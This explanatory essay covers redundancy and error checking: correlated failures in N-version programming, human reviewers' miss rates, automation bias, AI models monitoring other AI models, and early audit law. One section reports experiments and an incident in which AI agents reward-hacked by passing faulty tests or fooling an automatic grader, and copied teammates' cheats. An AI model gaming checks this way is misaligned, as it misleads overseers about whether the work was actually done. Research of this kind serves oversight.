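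Perrow did discuss one event with a fixed date, warning that "Y2K could be the quintessential Normal Accident" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). He meant that computers misreading the year 2000 might set off a cascade of failures. No such cascade occurred, but this counts only slightly against the theory, since he wrote "could" and organisations had spent years repairing their programs.

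A stricter version of the theory could be tested. Engineers who didn't know the accident records could rate individual designs for complexity and coupling. If the theory is right, higher-rated designs should have more accidents from unforeseen interactions than lower-rated ones with similar hazards and use. It would count against the theory if they didn't, or if such accidents became much rarer while the designs stayed equally complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called for testing the theory on new systems, using more rigorous concepts.

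A claim that an accident is inevitable is also incomplete without a time period. Small annual risks accumulate over the years, just as small failure rates accumulate over the steps of a task. If the annual probability stays constant and the years are independent, an accident eventually becomes almost certain, but that may take far longer than the system will be in use.

| Annual probability per plant | One plant for 50 years | 400 plants for 50 years |
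|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 2% |

An accident that the owner of one system can reasonably expect never to see may therefore be likely somewhere in the industry. Even with unlimited time, an accident is certain only if its annual probability doesn't fall too fast. If that probability starts at 1 in 100 and halves every year, the chance of ever having an accident is less than 2%.

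Few serious accidents become catastrophes. Perrow cites a US government finding that 17 chemical releases in 20 years had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, where thousands died. None killed on that scale, because other conditions, such as a large population nearby, were missing. His case for abandoning a technology therefore needs an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do, and a comparison with the alternatives, neither of which his chart provides.

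## When a second check adds protection

Extra layers of defence help most when their weaknesses are unrelated, and the benefit can be calculated with probability theory. The same calculation applies to spare parts in a machine, programs that vote on an answer, and people who review one another's work.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Redundancy means having more parts than a task needs, so that some can fail without spoiling the result. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how redundancy can make a machine more reliable than its parts.

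His simplest method feeds the same input to three copies of a machine and takes the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability *η* and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3*η*² − 2*η*³

Three copies that are each wrong 1% of the time therefore produce a wrong majority only about 0.03% of the time. But the part that counts the votes can fail too. If it reverses the result with probability *ε*, the chance of a wrong output is

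*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If the vote counter fails once in 1,000 operations, the figure rises to about 0.13%, and the counter accounts for roughly three-quarters of that. A long chain of such votes can limit errors only if *ε* is below one in six. Above that, the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann got below the limit set by the last part by replacing each wire with a bundle and reading the message from the share of active wires. At least 93% active meant "yes" and at most 7% meant "no". With parts that fail in 0.5% of operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions less than once in a billion operations. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000-fold redundancy to average eight hours between errors.

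All this assumes that every part fails independently and with the same constant probability. Von Neumann called the assumption unrealistic because a part's failure rate may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings. He also had to shuffle the wires within each bundle, since otherwise a mistake could keep circulating through the same parts.

### The cost of correlated misses

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are statistically independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

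*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each checker misses 10%, independent checkers together miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Correlation between two checkers' misses matters more when the checkers are good. If each independently misses one error in 1,000, both miss one in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

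A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of correct items and either can stop the work, two independent checkers stop almost 10% of correct items. Correlated checkers stop fewer because their false alarms overlap more often.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, several components or checkers fail together for the same reason. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

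Hardware engineers separate redundant parts so that a common cause is less likely to make them fail together. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) lists separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding. These precautions protect against wear and damage, but not against a mistake in a design that all the parts share. Case studies from the NASA Office of Logic Design also identify manufacturing faults, testing errors, faulty design software and wrong documentation as common causes.

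Copies of one program contain the same faults, so they fail on the same inputs. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having several teams write their own versions from one specification and taking a majority vote on the versions' outputs. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

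### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment reported in full in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification and without discussing the work. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

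Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and all the shared faults that the researchers had analysed occurred at both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these values.

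Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual student programming instead of their disciplined method, and that the programs were too small and poorly tested. They also pointed to their own six-version study, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any their critics had published. The six-version study counted identical faults, but a vote fails whenever most versions are wrong on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. The study's 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ.

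The best evidence against the assumption that separately written programs fail independently was a replication by a NASA-led group that included a critic of the original experiment. The group ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption. The critics could still be right that stricter methods produce fewer shared faults, but nobody had run a controlled comparison. Both sides had also relied on student programmers and small programs.

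*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) shows from the experiment's data that separate versions do add protection, although some later writers took the experiment to mean they are useless. A pair with one version from each university failed together on about 11 inputs in a million, which is 64 times less often than the average single version failed but 30 times more often than independence predicts. By the formula above, a correlation of less than 0.02 accounts for all of that 30-fold difference.

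### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let *θ* be the share of programmers whose version would fail on a given input. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

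*p*² + the variance of *θ*

where *p* is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice versions written in complete isolation will still tend to fail together.

The same holds for people who check work. Suppose a tenth of errors are subtle, and each checker misses 55% of the subtle ones and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Two such checkers, even if they never communicate, will both miss 3.25% of errors, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.25 between their misses.

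Adding more versions of a program helps, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. In one illustrative case, Eckhardt and Lee found that a majority vote needed 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, when five would have been enough if failures were independent. On any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

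### When two checkers rely on each other

The formula assumes *p* is fixed, but a second check can change how carefully people do the first. The first checker may skim because someone else will look later, and the second may skim because someone has already signed off on the work. Avižienis suggested a similar reduction in checking for software, where combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification testing might cut costs while increasing reliability.

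Suppose a careful checker working alone misses 10% of errors. A colleague joins, both relax, and each now misses 20%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12%, which is more than the careful checker missed alone. At that correlation, the pair does better than the careful checker only if each misses less than about 17%. If their misses were independent, the relaxed pair would miss only 4%, and their reduced effort might be justified.

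Checkers can also rely on each other by treating agreement as proof of correctness. Some engineers proposed testing critical software by running two versions on many inputs and investigating only the disagreements. This saves work because nobody has to determine the right answers, but it can't reveal an error that both versions make. Knight and Leveson point out that researchers in two earlier experiments tested their programs this way, so they could have missed shared errors.

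### Making checks differ

A promising way to make a second check add protection is to identify what could mislead both checkers and change it for one of them. Sending the work to a second person or team is not enough, since programmers 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes.

| What to vary | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Recalculate the result another way instead of rereading the calculation | A flaw in the original method |
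| Information | Go back to the source records instead of the maker's summary | Omissions in the summary |
| Training | Include someone from another profession | Mistakes that one profession teaches |
| Incentives | Choose a checker whose pay does not depend on approval | Pressure to overlook problems |
| Timing | Record each verdict before the checkers compare notes, and check again after a period of use | Deference to the first verdict, and faults that appear only in use |

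Popov and colleagues use the term "forcing" diversity for the software version of this, in which a project requires different designs and development processes for each version. If different methods make different inputs hard, two versions could in principle fail together even less often than versions that fail independently. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a project will achieve this, but in their analysis, forcing diversity is better than only developing the versions separately when developers are unsure how reliable each method will be. A simple hard-wired backup that may be perfect, like the one at Sizewell B, differs even more in method.

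A much less skilled second checker can add almost as much protection as a skilled one if their misses are independent of the first checker's. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, a second who independently misses 60% leaves 6% of all errors undetected. A second checker who also misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 5.5% undetected.

### AI systems that check AI systems

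Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the approach again. Developers also use models to grade and monitor other models. Both practices work better if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would also tempt people, but the study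 did not test people for comparison.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key for other models, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote didn't show which one.

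In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from other research on different questions. Under the correction for related test prompts, three models with errors correlated at 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models.

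The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* advises using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. The evidence supports this, but the gain may be modest. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only slightly more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on the other.

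### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that read one another's work can also come to share errors during a task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

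When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the effect varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

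Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Even when a cheat is rejected, other agents can still see code that passes the faulty test. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told, in an added line, that an audit had reversed an acceptance.

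The timing of the warning mattered more. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was not yet labeled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work, and basing acceptance on hidden tests.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a less controlled case from Google DeepMind. A team of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems in about an hour when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the team's shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved. Keeping rejected work out of shared records might slow this kind of spread, but Vaid leaves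 testing this to future experiments.

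## How many errors human reviewers catch

The calculations about second checks assumed round figures for the share of errors a checker misses. Researchers who measured that share in several kinds of work found that careful people often miss between a fifth and a half of the errors. The share depends on the kind of error, how rare errors are, and whether a machine has already suggested an answer.

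### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss an error or raise a false alarm about a correct item. Psychologists study such judgements using signal detection theory, which separates two influences on these mistakes. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from correct ones. The threshold is how suspicious an item must look before the reviewer objects.

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 items, 10 of which contain errors. The reviewer's suspicion varies from item to item along a bell curve and averages two standard deviations higher for faulty items than for correct ones.

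| When the reviewer objects | Share of errors missed | Share of correct items flagged | Result for the 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| At slight suspicion | 7% | 31% | 0.7 misses, 305 false alarms |
| At moderate suspicion | 16% | 16% | 1.6 misses, 157 false alarms |
| At strong suspicion | 31% | 7% | 3.1 misses, 66 false alarms |
| Only when nearly sure | 50% | 2% | 5 misses, 23 false alarms |

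The reviewer's sensitivity is the same in every row. Telling the reviewer to object more readily only moves them up the table, where they miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. Reducing both kinds of mistake takes higher sensitivity, perhaps from training or a clearer view of the evidence. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, which many studies of review leave out.

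The best threshold for flagging a case depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) estimate that experts reading mammograms in Europe, Australasia and North America miss 90,000 cancers a year and send up to 7 million healthy women for further tests.

### Inspecting text, code and spreadsheets

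*Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, collects detection rates from studies in which people examined every word, statement or formula.

| Work checked | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Misspellings that are not words, such as "ther" | 85–95% |
| Misspellings that form another word | About 70% |
| Program code, one inspector | 40–60% |
| Program code, a group of inspectors | 70–80% |
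| Spreadsheets with planted errors, one inspector | 50–60% |

The same paper reports that people write 95% to 98% of formulas correctly. If an author gets 97% right and an inspector finds 55% of the mistakes, more than one formula in 100 is still wrong. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), inspectors find nearly 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas, but far fewer errors of logic or omission.

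Planted errors can make a check look better than it is. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports an experiment in which 33 people found about half of 97 errors that spreadsheet authors had made naturally, while two auditing programs flagged less than 1% of them. Of these errors, 84% were mistakes in the author's plan. Such programs had found 50% to 80% of errors in earlier studies, but researchers had planted those errors, mostly of kinds the programs were designed to catch.

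Software companies have reported higher rates from their own work. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an IBM product for which inspections found 82% of the known defects. The inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, while tests of individual program units found 8. The true share was probably lower, because the known defects exclude any that everyone missed.

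IBM's formal inspections had separate stages for preparation, inspection and rework. Most companies now use a lighter review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for giving the job to AI agents, cites Microsoft research that concluded code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. Reviewers at Microsoft mostly commented on style and small improvements, and the main benefit was that colleagues learned about one another's code.

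Visual inspection at work can be much less reliable. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always followed the rule, but the second nurse rarely checked independently. Many checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. Primed checks led to no fewer errors than a check by one nurse, and the errors were no less serious. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

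Medication errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked a medicine that no rule required them to, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. People may check better when they see a reason to, but nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general.

Other workplace studies are no more encouraging. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The rate was 29% lower with two checkers, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. A systematic review described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* judged the evidence insufficient, partly because most studies did not establish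 whether the second check was independent.

People may skip most of a checking procedure. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared a drug in a room with deliberate hazards. They caught or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong one or the wrong strength. The median participant completed one of the seven steps in the double-check.

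### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in a laboratory by asking Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

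Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decline. Some experiments found that observers raised their threshold over time, while others found that their sensitivity fell. A third possibility is that people stop looking for part of the watch, which would reduce both correct detections and false alarms. In their September editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say that explaining it remains a central problem.

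The decline in detection over time is much less robust outside the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the decline, but only four were from working settings. One early report on radar operators found a decline, but a later study of 16 operators did not. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norwegian breast screening, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases than at the start of a session, but their false alarms fell by 19%.

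Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. Two of 360 experts independently examined each woman's images. The experts detected a steady share of cancers over as many as 200 cases without a break. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, almost entirely because there were fewer false alarms, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. In half the data, the two experts examined the cases in opposite orders and both showed the same trend, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain it.

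These experts chose their own pace and breaks, unlike Mackworth's observers. The result is a good argument against forcing skilled readers to stop every 20 minutes, but it may not apply to people who must monitor a screen at a fixed pace.

### Rare errors

Targets are far more common in most laboratory searches than in real work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on this difference. People missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained a target, and 30% when only 1% did.

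As makers improve, their reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. If half of 10,000 items are faulty and reviewers miss 7% of the faulty ones, 350 errors get through. If only 1% are faulty and reviewers miss 30% of those, 30 get through. That is far fewer, but only 7 would have gotten through if reviewers had still missed 7%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, a difference in standard deviations, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by 1.80, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. This shift corresponds to moving down the rows of the first table. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

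Laboratory studies probably exaggerate the effect. It was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. Larger studies also found smaller shifts, which may mean that some small studies with weak results went unpublished.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, rare targets and long periods of monitoring may cause misses in much the same way.

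### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. It can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a problem the machine did not flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

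Physicians trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on using AI critically. All could consult advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases for half the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so the difference on the three with flawed advice was probably larger. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

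Experts may defer to AI less often in tasks close to their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and good advice led them to correct a mistake in 29. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher than 7%. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

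*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. People can also trust advice too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Military Academy cadets and members of the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

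Checking an AI agent's finished work may be harder than judging a single suggestion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied tests missed. The researchers had warned participants that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code.

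Participants fixed 10 of 36 such faults (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. When they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had fixed the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 minutes when they had not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

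A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

### People and AI together

Having a person review AI output is worthwhile on average only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

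| Experiments included | Combination compared with the better of the two (Hedges' *g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as a reviewer does.

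Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the last two rows. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. When the task was classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

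Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. They did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the newest models.

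If AI keeps improving relative to its reviewers, human involvement will lower average accuracy in more cases, as it does with the hotel reviews. But a reviewer who spoils ten trivial answers and prevents one disaster can still be worth having.

### What improves review

Checklists have a poor record in software review, though they are a popular remedy for missed defects. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers with a checklist found 35% of defects and those without one found 43%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two earlier experiments on software requirements also found no benefit from checklists. Research cited in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* found that reviewers' expertise predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the review procedure made little difference.

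Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), though users like it less than easier designs, as *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the pathology experts gave their own estimates first and still abandoned correct ones. A related technique, which makes people stop and question their own reasoning, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students in a 2014 trial cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026).

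Explanations from the AI have less consistent effects. They can increase over-reliance, though *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people working alone.

A warning about a particular answer may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 physicians received six cases with ChatGPT advice that was wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on the judgements of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings will help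 less if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Reviewers also need an easy way to flag errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it.

Planting test errors can reduce reviewers' tendency to miss rare targets, within limits. Airports already do this by inserting false images of weapons into scans of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls. Adding searches with a planted target and feedback raised detection of real targets without increasing false alarms. But when students searched for both T and O and the researchers planted only one of them, detection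 of the other did not improve. In an eye-tracking version, the researchers planted both letters, one more often than the other, and overall detection rose from 68% to 76%.

An airport or a software company that plants only familiar threats may therefore not improve its reviewers' ability to find new ones. Earlier research also suggests that planting threats may increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forced delays and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

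The evidence for limiting workload comes mainly from workplaces. *Fatigue in radiology* reports that trainee radiologists on shifts longer than ten hours had major discrepancies in 2% of their readings in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In a study of 2.9 million examinations, longer shifts and higher volumes were also associated with more major discrepancies. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on US patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

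Naito argues that hiring reviewers cannot keep up for long if AI makes submissions grow at a compound rate. If the work of review grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would keep pace for about 2.6 years. He proposes capping how much work enters review. His model relies on assumed growth rates.

A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to intervene, and that responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure an effect. The aircraft carriers where any sailor could halt flight operations are a real example of such power, but the research on them did not measure its effect either.

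## Audit in finance

The owners of a large company rarely see its warehouses or bank statements. They judge the managers by accounts the managers keep, and those accounts may contain mistakes or lies. Managers who want to keep their jobs, earn a bonus or borrow more money have a reason to make the business look healthier than it is. An audit gives owners and lenders an opinion on the accounts from someone who did not prepare them.

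Businesses had ways of catching errors long before they had outside auditors. In double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants were using by the fourteenth century, a clerk records each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. If the total debits and credits differ, someone has made a mistake. But the totals still agree if the clerk leaves out a transaction or records an invented sale in both accounts.

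Dividing duties makes such lies harder to tell. If one employee handles the cash, another keeps the records and a third approves payments, a thief among them needs an accomplice. This offers little protection against a dishonest manager who gives all three their orders.

### How suspicious an auditor must be

British company law guarded against dishonest managers by letting shareholders choose the auditors. A banking act of 1844, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, required joint stock banks to arrange a yearly audit by at least two people elected by the shareholders. No director could be an auditor, and every shareholder was to receive the auditors' report. The *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act 1845* also provided for elected auditors, but its single sentence on their work required only that they receive the accounts from the directors "and to examine the same".

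In 1892, accountants still disagreed about what this duty involved (Chandler, 1996, *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*). The English Court of Appeal soon settled the matter in two cases. The second concerned the Kingston Cotton Mill, whose manager overstated its stocks of cotton and yarn for four years. The company paid dividends out of profits it had not made, and collapsed in 1894.

*The Duties of Auditors*, an 1896 editorial in the Hawke's Bay Herald, quotes the judgment at length. The auditors had copied the value of the stock from a summary signed by the manager, and this was stated on the balance sheet. A lower court ordered them to repay the dividends because the company's other books would have exposed the fraud. For example, suppose a mill starts the year with 100 tonnes of cotton, buys 500 and sells 400 tonnes of yarn. If a fifth of the cotton goes to waste, the yarn used up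 500 tonnes, so 100 should remain. A manager who reports 180 would need to explain the extra 80.

The Court of Appeal agreed that such a comparison would have revealed the fraud, but it overturned the order. It held that taking stock was not part of an auditor's duty, and that auditors with no grounds for suspicion could rely on a manager whom everyone trusted. In the best-known passage, quoted in Going Concern's *The Duty of an Auditor Back in 1896*, Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watchdog not a bloodhound". According to *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor* (Chandler, 1998), the image was already in common use.

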